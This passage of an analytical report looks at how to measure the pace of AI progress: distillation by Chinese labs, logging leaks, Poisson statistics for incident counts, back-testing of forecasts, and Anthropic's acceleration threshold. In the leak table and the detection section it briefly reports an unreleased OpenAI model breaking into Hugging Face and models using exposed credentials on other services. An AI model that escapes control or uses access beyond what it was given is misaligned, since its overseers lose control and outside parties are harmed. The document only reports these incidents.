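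These replies don't address the account data, which only the American companies hold. But those companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and nobody outside them has verified their counts. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. A second accusation makes it more likely that Moonshot was distilling, but it is little evidence of how much Moonshot gained.

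### Whether followers have caught up faster

Chinese models haven't steadily closed the gap with American ones. On Hacker News, gmays, in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, shared an Epoch AI finding that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, gives approximate ECI scores that an observer can convert into months at the usual 14 points a year:

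| Date | American lead in ECI points | Approximate lead in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 5 | 4 |

SCSP read the first two gaps off a chart, and the third compares Fable 5 with Kimi K3. Allowing for the error in Fable 5's score alone, the July lead could be from about one to seven months. The lead tripled during 2025, when the US agencies say the distillation campaigns were already under way. If distillation was narrowing the lead, other factors outweighed it that year. SCSP says that convergence in scores doesn't prove that distillation caused it.

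The lag also depends on whether it is measured from the internal or the public model. K3 scores about 158, a level that Mythos Preview had already passed. K3 came out 142 days after Anthropic's staff first used a version of Mythos and 100 days after the announcement, but no more than 45 days after the release of Fable 5. Measuring from public releases therefore understates the lag when frontier developers hold back their models.

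*Several-fold savings from distillation*

The effect of distillation is better estimated by how much compute it saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models after DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs. The largest scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1. Reaching such scores by pretraining alone would have taken several times more compute, and more than a hundred times more for a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI weakly guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a competitor's compute.

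An observer can turn such a saving into time by dividing it by the growth of effective compute at the frontier:

months saved = 12 × ln(compute saving) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a leading developer, a threefold saving equals about 4 months of growth and a fivefold saving about 6. If it grows only tenfold, the same savings equal about 6 and 8 months. On these assumptions, a company that is 7 months behind with distillation might be about a year behind without it. But the gain happens only once, so a follower would need ever larger savings to keep closing the gap.

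Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, is more sceptical. It estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. It doubts that distillation was crucial for these companies, or that its effect would be easy to measure as a change in the lag.

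Anthropic's later counts weaken the part of this argument that rests on volume. DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The other part still holds, because large-scale reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. A company therefore still needs its own chips and training environments, no matter how many answers it copies.

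*Hacking skills as a possible exception*

Distillation may matter more for a single skill. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American company's best model. In September, less than six months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic warned that GLM 5.3 rivalled it at hacking. The skill and the timing both fit, which makes this the best available case of distillation shortening a lag. But nobody has published results for a version of GLM 5.3 trained without the copied solutions.

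Sources disagree about whether distilled models are weaker than the originals. A White House memo from April said that they "do not replicate the full performance" of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of the earlier GLM 5.1 as an example.

Researchers could test the effect of distillation by giving two copies of an open-weight model the same amount of extra training, one on a stronger model's answers and the other on its own. The difference in ECI score, divided by 14, would give the head start in years. Anthropic's safeguards also provide a rough natural experiment, because Zhipu gave up on Fable's hacking skills and switched to models with weaker protection. If distillation matters a lot, Chinese models should fall further behind in the skills that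 American companies protect best.

Followers can't distill a leading developer's model if they can't access it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Keeping models internal therefore widens the real gap between leaders and followers, while making the gap between their public models look small.

### Planned open-weight releases

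The release of Kimi K3 should be listed separately from leaks, because Moonshot chose to publish the weights, all 2.8 trillion parameters, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported the same day. If Moonshot did copy Claude's answers to build K3, that copying does belong in the record of leaks.

The distinction between leaks and planned releases matters because planned releases probably spread far more capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index the day after its announcement, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Mistral leak made a model that close to the frontier publicly available. Recording K3 as a leak would suggest that security had failed, when the company had made a business decision to release it.

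### What to write down for each event

A useful record needs five facts about each event: what type it was, when it happened, when the public learned of it, which model it concerned and who has confirmed it. Here are five entries from 2026:

| Event and type | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Model concerned | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft announcement (facts about a model) | Unknown | 26 March | Claude Mythos Preview | Developer |
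| Claude Code source code (product code) | Unknown | 31 March | None | Press report |
| Alibaba campaign (distillation) | 22 April to 5 June | 25 June | Claude | Accuser only |
| Hugging Face break-in (escape) | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Unreleased OpenAI prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer and victim |
| Kimi K3 (distillation) | Before 16 July | 22 July | Claude Fable 5 | US government; China denies it |

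Trends should be plotted by the date of the event, because disclosures come in batches. If plotted by disclosure date, the seven companies in Anthropic's September publication would look like a sudden increase, although the campaigns with known dates ran from March to July.

The record also needs a fixed rule for what counts as one event. One reasonable rule is to count each company's campaign as one event and update the existing entry when later reports cover the same campaign. Otherwise, Alibaba would appear twice, since the June and September figures both cover May and early June. Adding the 28.8 million exchanges to the 151 million would count that period twice.

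Some entries will stay uncertain for a while. In the week it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI also described another escape, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the same unreleased model. The observer should enter it separately, note who made the connection and wait for confirmation. Corrections should go next to the original text, not replace it. For example, OpenAI first called its prototype a "pre-release" model, which could have led readers to expect a public release soon, but the description changed a week later.

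### How easily chance produces a bad year

Leaks are so rare that a yearly count is very weak evidence of a change. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count when events happen independently at a constant average rate:

P(k events) = λ<sup>k</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup> / k!

Here λ is the average number of events a year. The table compares a normal rate of two a year with a rate that has doubled to four:

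| Events in a year | Probability if the rate is 2 | Probability if the rate is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 37.1% |

If two events a year are normal, five or more occur by chance in about 5% of years. An observer who raises the alarm at five events would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Even if the true rate doubled, the alarm would fail to go off in 63% of years.

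Watching several types of event makes false alarms more common. If five independent types each average two events a year, there is a 24% chance that at least one type will have five or more in a given year. An observer who notices a rise in escapes, for example, should ask whether a rise in distillation or leaked weights would have seemed just as significant.

Real leaks also come in clusters, which the Poisson distribution doesn't allow for. Anthropic's two leaks in March came five days apart, and reporters may have been looking harder after the first. If leaks always came in pairs, with an average of one pair a year, the average would still be two leaks a year, but the chance of five or more would rise from 5% to 8%, because three pairs would be enough.

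The normal rate is uncertain. Six events in three years give an average of two a year, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.7 to 4.4. If the true rate were near the upper end, a year with five events would be ordinary.

### Why the count can rise without faster progress

The record includes only events that somebody detects and then discloses:

recorded events = actual events × share detected × share disclosed

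Suppose ten incidents happen every year. If companies detect 40% of them and disclose half of those, the record will contain an average of two a year. If detection improves to 80% and disclosure to 75%, the average rises to six, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. The chance of recording at least five in a year rises from 5% to 71%.

Detection improved in 2026. Hugging Face first noticed the July break-in through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Anthropic strengthened its tools for spotting distillation around the launch of Fable 5, so part of the rise between its February and September counts may come from better detection. Investigating one incident can also uncover others. While reviewing the break-in, OpenAI found that its models had used exposed passwords or keys for a few accounts on other services.

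Companies may also become more willing to report cases. Anthropic and OpenAI want governments to act against distillation, which gives them a reason to publish cases they might once have handled quietly. New legal duties to report incidents and more journalists covering AI would also increase the number of recorded cases.

More valuable models attract more attempts, even if they are improving at the usual speed. Interconnects notes that Claude's skill at agent work made it a more useful teacher in early 2026 than earlier versions were. More customers also mean more accounts to steal and more transcripts for resellers to collect. Better protection can lower the count. If every developer had safeguards that made companies give up, as Zhipu did with Fable, the record might contain fewer campaigns even while models improved faster than ever.

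Developers could correct for better detection by running their newest tools on old logs. OpenAI did something like this after the July incident, when it used improved monitoring to search past training runs for the same kinds of behaviour. If a company applied one detector to its logs from 2025 and 2026 and reported incidents per million agent runs, neither better detection nor heavier use could explain a rise. A rise still wouldn't show that research had sped up, since a model can become more inclined to break rules without becoming more capable.

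## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Since late 2024, forecasters have published enough dated predictions to check which indicators would have warned of the speed-up. These checks need care, because it's easy to find an indicator that seems to have predicted a change once you know the change happened.

### How to run a fair back-test

An observer picks a past date and uses only the data available then. Before looking at the outcome, they choose the indicator, the starting point, the method and the date of comparison. They then extrapolate, measure the error and repeat the exercise with a simple trend line. If the trend line is more accurate, the forecast added nothing, even if its error was small.

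A forecaster's hit rate means little without a baseline like this. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 57% if a partial hit counts as half. That would be excellent for surprising predictions but poor for predictions that existing trends would continue.

METR's original seven-month doubling time is a good example to test. When METR published it in March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The extrapolation is:

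predicted horizon = 1 hour × 2<sup>months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet / doubling time</sup>

METR also said at the time that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024. But that estimate was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026. The table compares both the seven-month trend and a four-month one with what happened.

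| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | Measured horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 19 | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about 40 hours |

Errors here are measured in doublings, log₂(measured/predicted). The seven-month trend was too low by 0.4 doublings for GPT-5, then by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.6. The growing error suggests that the trend's rate is wrong, because an error caused by one unusual model should shrink when later models come out. On the seven-month trend, models would have reached 40 hours in spring 2028, about a year and a half later than they did. The four-month trend was never off by more than about three quarters of a doubling. METR changed its tasks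 during this period, so the last two measurements are less comparable with the first two.

So the better forecast was already available in March 2025, but METR's headline figure was defensible, because six models are very little evidence for a new rate. The sensible course was to write down both trends and see which one later models fit.

Choosing the indicator after the fact can reverse the conclusion. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3, while the 50% horizon kept rising quickly, so people who had expected a slowdown and people who had expected an acceleration could each cite a series in their favor. As with leaks, having many series to choose from makes this worse, because one is likely to move shortly before a trend break by chance.

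### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The best set of predictions for 2025 comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during that time, so some of them knew its scores when they answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

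| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

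On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. Predicting no change from the scores after o3 would have been off by 30 points, so the forecasters clearly had some ability to predict progress. A trend line would be a tougher baseline, but some of the benchmarks were too new to have one. FrontierMath, for example, was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

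Forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were wrong for different reasons. Many people who explained their Cybench forecasts cited the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, people expected scores to rise rapidly to the benchmark's ceiling, but the scores didn't.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results a year ahead about as well as those who expected it later. A good record on such forecasts is therefore weak evidence about who is right on longer-term questions.

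Forecasters did much worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure and still been far below the result.

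Forecasting each company's revenue separately would have helped, because the combined total hid the growth of Anthropic, the fastest-growing of them. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was $0.9 billion at the end of 2024. Tenfold growth from there and threefold growth from OpenAI's $5.5 billion would have given a total of $25.5 billion, even without xAI.

### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

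*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI automating coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors describe it as faster than their median forecasts, so progress could fall behind the scenario without proving them wrong. They grade it by comparing actual progress with predicted progress over the same period:

pace = actual gain / predicted gain

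The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion at the end of the year instead of $18 billion. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

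That figure depends on several choices. It averages over categories of prediction, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The time-horizon grade depends even more on the choice of baseline. Progress ran at 66% of the pace in the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from their model.

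*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the grade had risen to 70–90% by August 2026. But the update dropped the old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from grading a different set of predictions. Using the same set on both dates would have avoided this problem.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate for Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Eleven days later, Naam compared the scenario with real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

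Both comparisons can be right, since one concerns the pace of research and the other concerns the length of the messy tasks AI can finish alone. The first matters more for the scenario, which is mainly about AI speeding up AI research. But the evidence for it comes from one company, and METR's estimate is very uncertain.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lengthened their timelines during 2025, then shortened them in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, meaning AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They made these changes partly because they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

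After METR's report, all the authors expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7-fold, and gives a median of February 2027. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a large speed-up had been less than 4%. The new date therefore comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, so there is little reason to trust it to within a few months.

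### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence for the end of the year. The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because the trend might have sped up.

The forecast was too low. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra then guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. That second forecast now looks too high, because METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, puts recent models at about one working week. It might still be right, though, because Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure a 100-hour horizon.

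Cotra's forecast for the ECI was 169. The best score at the time was 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been growing by 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached exactly 169, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 174. The size of the miss depends on where the trend line starts:

| Starting point | Growth per year | Trend in November 2026 | Fable 5.2 above trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, August 2025, at 150 | 14 points | 167.5 | 6.5 points |
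| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025, at 154 | 15.5 points | 169 | 5 points |
| AI Futures Project's figure for August 2026, 161 | 15 points | 164.5 | 9.5 points |

The last line misses by the most because it starts in August 2026, when the best models were below the trend from GPT-5. Part of the autumn jump was therefore a return to that trend. Even the smallest miss is about four months of progress, but the error in a single model's score can be more than three points.

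*METR Time Horizons* forecast a slowdown, with a best guess that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so for much longer. The slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The argument could still be right, since the forecast allowed until 2027 and help from AI may have kept progress fast while the gains from reinforcement learning faded.

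Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In 2025, Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by August of that year, though this was not a median forecast. GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

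Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why Greenblatt was sceptical of Anthropic's prediction. AI's recent results in mathematics go a long way towards meeting the prediction's standard in that field. But Hong found that the best public models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of its own employees. The prediction's deadline is still a few months away.

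### How far AI would speed up its own development

The forecasts that matter most for early warning are about the progress multiplier, and they were clearly too low if METR's estimate is right. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times, or 1.7 counting only the part it attributed to AI. Greenblatt's upper figure is a 30% increase, less than half of the 70% that METR attributed to AI.

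Most of the gap seems to come from how much to discount researchers' estimates of their own productivity gains. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff gave a median gain of 2x in February and an average of 4x for Mythos Preview in April. Greenblatt thought the true gain in April was about 1.6x. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 1.6x productivity gain gives a progress multiplier of 1.2, in the middle of Greenblatt's range. A 4x gain gives about 1.75, very close to METR's later figure.

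Self-reports still need to be discounted. The 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October would imply much faster progress than METR found. The April figure may have matched by luck, and it described an earlier date.

The AI Futures Project's August model had a similar problem. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made coding twice as fast, with the gain over unaided coding speed doubling every five months. That implies a coding uplift of about 2.5 in November. Even if AI had sped up every other part of research by as much, Redwood's formula would give a progress multiplier of only about 1.4.

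These forecasts were wrong only if the estimate of what happened is right. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If the overall pace doubled and AI supplied half of the increase, AI's multiplier would be 2/1.5, or 1.33, just above Greenblatt's range. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. So Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but it's unclear by how much.

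METR's report also surprised Davidson (2026), who wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He took the result as evidence that extra labour can speed up research even when compute is scarce, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because the developers had been saying similar things for months.

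### The record

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Indicator | Prediction | Outcome | Direction of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Average of four benchmark scores, end of 2025 | 62.5% | 69.1% | Slightly too slow |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | Revenue of three developers, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| March 2025 | METR's seven-month trend | 50% time horizon, September 2026 | 6.6 hours | About 40 hours | Too slow |
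| March 2025 | Anthropic | Arrival of "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not settled | Open |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| 2025 | Greenblatt's fast case | 50% time horizon, August 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours | Too fast |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too slow |
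| January 2026 | Cotra | ECI, end of 2026 | 169 | 174 by November | Too slow |
| February 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too fast so far |
| Early 2026 | *METR Time Horizons* | Doubling time, 2026–27 | Back to 7 months | 3.6 months in November | Too slow so far |
| By November 2026 | Greenblatt | Speed-up in 2026 | 1.15–1.3× | About 2×, or 1.7× from AI | Probably too slow |
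| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's model | Speed-up from AI, November 2026 | Less than 4% chance of 1.7× or more | About 1.7× | Probably too slow |

### What the errors have in common

Some forecasts for 2025 predicted too much progress and others too little, but nearly all the forecasts for 2026 predicted too little. This is weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems, because four rows concern the time horizon, the last two depend on the same METR report, and many of the forecasters read and advise each other. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the errors are smaller than they appear.

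Forecasters mostly did well when the rate stayed the same and worse when it changed. The four-month doubling time predicted the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 almost perfectly, and the ECI followed its trend closely until the autumn of 2026. But METR's original trend failed because horizons had started to grow faster, and the forecasts of AI's contribution failed because that contribution seems to have grown several times faster than people assumed.

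Revenue and SWE-bench Verified don't fit this pattern. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year for some time, so a forecaster who extrapolated that trend would have done better than the survey. SWE-bench Verified scores levelled off below the ceiling forecasters had expected. Many people erred by departing from a trend without a good enough reason, or by extrapolating through a range where the benchmark stopped behaving normally.

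Testing whether any indicator gave early warning means separating two dates. Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. Several indicators moved between those dates:

- **Staff reports.** Anthropic's staff doubled their estimate of AI's help between February and April 2026.
- **Anthropic's own index.** In April, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports, the company's figures showed growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break came at Opus 4.5. That is 1.86 times as fast, almost the same as METR's main result seven months later.
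- **Code output.** In July, Kwa used Anthropic's code count to estimate that AI had more than doubled researchers' output.
- **A system card.** Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report.

All of these indicators moved well before most forecasters changed their minds, but none clearly moved before progress sped up. The code count comes closest, since output per person had already reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025. But capability scores started rising faster in the same quarter, and quarterly data can't show which came first.

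The April figure from Anthropic's index is the most instructive case because it was nearly right, yet people had good reasons to doubt it. It relied heavily on one very large model. Placing the break at Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 would have made the new rate 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old one. Later models did not sustain that rate. An observer in April couldn't have known which break to trust, and choosing the 1.86 figure now because it matches METR's result would rely on hindsight, which a back-test should exclude.

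A few people did raise the possibility of a speed-up before it happened. In the August update, Brendan Halstead mentioned a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements that might push progress in 2026 above trend. In April, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised Greenblatt's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Neither predicted how much progress would speed up in 2026, so neither can count as a correct forecast.

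Forecasting surveys could fix this by including questions about rates as well as levels. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new edition of the survey that covers AI's effect on researchers' productivity, with results due after the end of the year. A better question for early warning would be how likely the ECI is to rise at least twice as fast over the next 12 months as over the last 24, with the models and starting date fixed in advance. The answers would show whether forecasters saw a change coming, and Epoch AI could grade them without relying on anyone's opinion about the cause.

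## Setting a threshold for action

Setting a threshold means choosing what to measure, the baseline to compare it with, the level that counts as a warning, who does the measuring and what to do once that level is reached. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration is the best example, because in 2026 the company came close enough to it that people argued about nearly every one of these choices.

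### What counts as crossing Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is a level of ability: the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a change of pace:

| Part of the rule | Anthropic's choice |
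| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Progress in overall AI capabilities |
| Baseline | Both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI |
| Level | Double the baseline, either observed or expected |
| Cause | Automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration |
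| Who decides | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |

In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so a doubled pace means 81-fold growth.

Whether progress crosses the threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose capability scores once rose by 10 points a year, later rose by 15 points a year for three model generations, and now rise by 24. The new pace is 2.4 times the first rate but only 1.6 times the second, so it doesn't cross the threshold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which isn't necessarily the company's fastest sustained rate.

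The July version also covered the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If progress without AI fell to half its old pace and AI doubled it back to where it was, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out AI's contribution. That is reasonable for a rule meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but if the slowdown came from a chip shortage that then ended, the pace could double with very little warning.

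Anthropic calls the threshold a "potential early warning" in its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. The scenario it fears most is effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. With a ninefold baseline, thousandfold growth is 3.1 times the normal pace, so a warning at twice the pace would come somewhat before growth reached that level. But if the baseline is 30-fold, as in the earlier example of a leading developer, doubling the pace gives 900-fold growth, and the warning would come at almost the same time as the low end of the feared scenario.

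### From a survey of 16 people to 1.97

Anthropic's February report said the risk from automated research was very low, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the evidence for this, which came primarily from a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could choose was a less than 50% chance that the model could do the job within three months, so the survey couldn't distinguish someone who thought the chance was 45% from someone who thought it was zero.

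Five people initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

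METR's more important objection was that AI could greatly speed up progress before it fully automated research. For example, it could run and analyse all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. METR recommended tracking leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

By August, the argument was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, said that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would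 have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means effective compute grows 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at an acceleration of 2, and no existing method can reliably tell these apart. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. With an estimate this close to 2, the company needed a good reason to think the pace wouldn't rise further.

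In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, argued that METR's assessment showed the company had already crossed it. METR said only that the July models had plausibly crossed it, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra's reading is reasonable, given that the rule requires only a plausible link to AI, but it depends on the choice of baseline. The filing is weaker evidence, because companies have legal reasons to mention risks that may never materialise.

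At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress between the August report's cut-off date and METR's review.

### Who checks, and what the company must do

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers models that the company has concluded are over the threshold. An outside reviewer is therefore not guaranteed a chance to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that it has not yet crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

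METR's reviews went further than the policy required, but Anthropic set the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their October review of another section. Anthropic made no redactions. For a rule with legal force, a regulator should receive the data on a fixed schedule and calculate the ratio itself.

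Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop training. Anthropic plans to have several protections in place by then, including much stronger security, AI analysis of logs from all critical development work, and better tests for attempts to bypass its safeguards. It commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it needs time to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This situation is unlikely while OpenAI's models are about as strong as Anthropic's. Anthropic also commits to a delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic has to match their protections.

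The policy used to be stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the company dropped a pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that AI would be safe. One executive argued that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic has also revised the threshold twice since February. Anthropic (2026) said the April change clarified its earlier language about compressing two years of progress into one. The second change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because advance commitments exist for such cases. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AI changes quickly and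 people should judge each revision on its merits.

Both arguments have some merit, and a company can largely address both by applying the old and new wording to the same data for a year. Readers could then see whether a revision had changed the result.

### Other places to draw the line

*AI accelerating AI progress*, a slide deck from before GPT-5, proposes a stricter rule. A company without adequate protections would pause if it made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in under 18 months. Those protections include security against both state attackers and the company's own AI, and sign-off from an outside body on high-stakes decisions. The same would apply if the company's AI could do a wide range of AI research tasks autonomously.

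This rule also uses a factor of 2, but it would trigger earlier than Anthropic's, which requires overall progress to double. The deck attributes about half of recent progress to software, so if compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Anthropic's rule would therefore trigger at roughly the level the deck classes as dangerous, a tripling of software progress.

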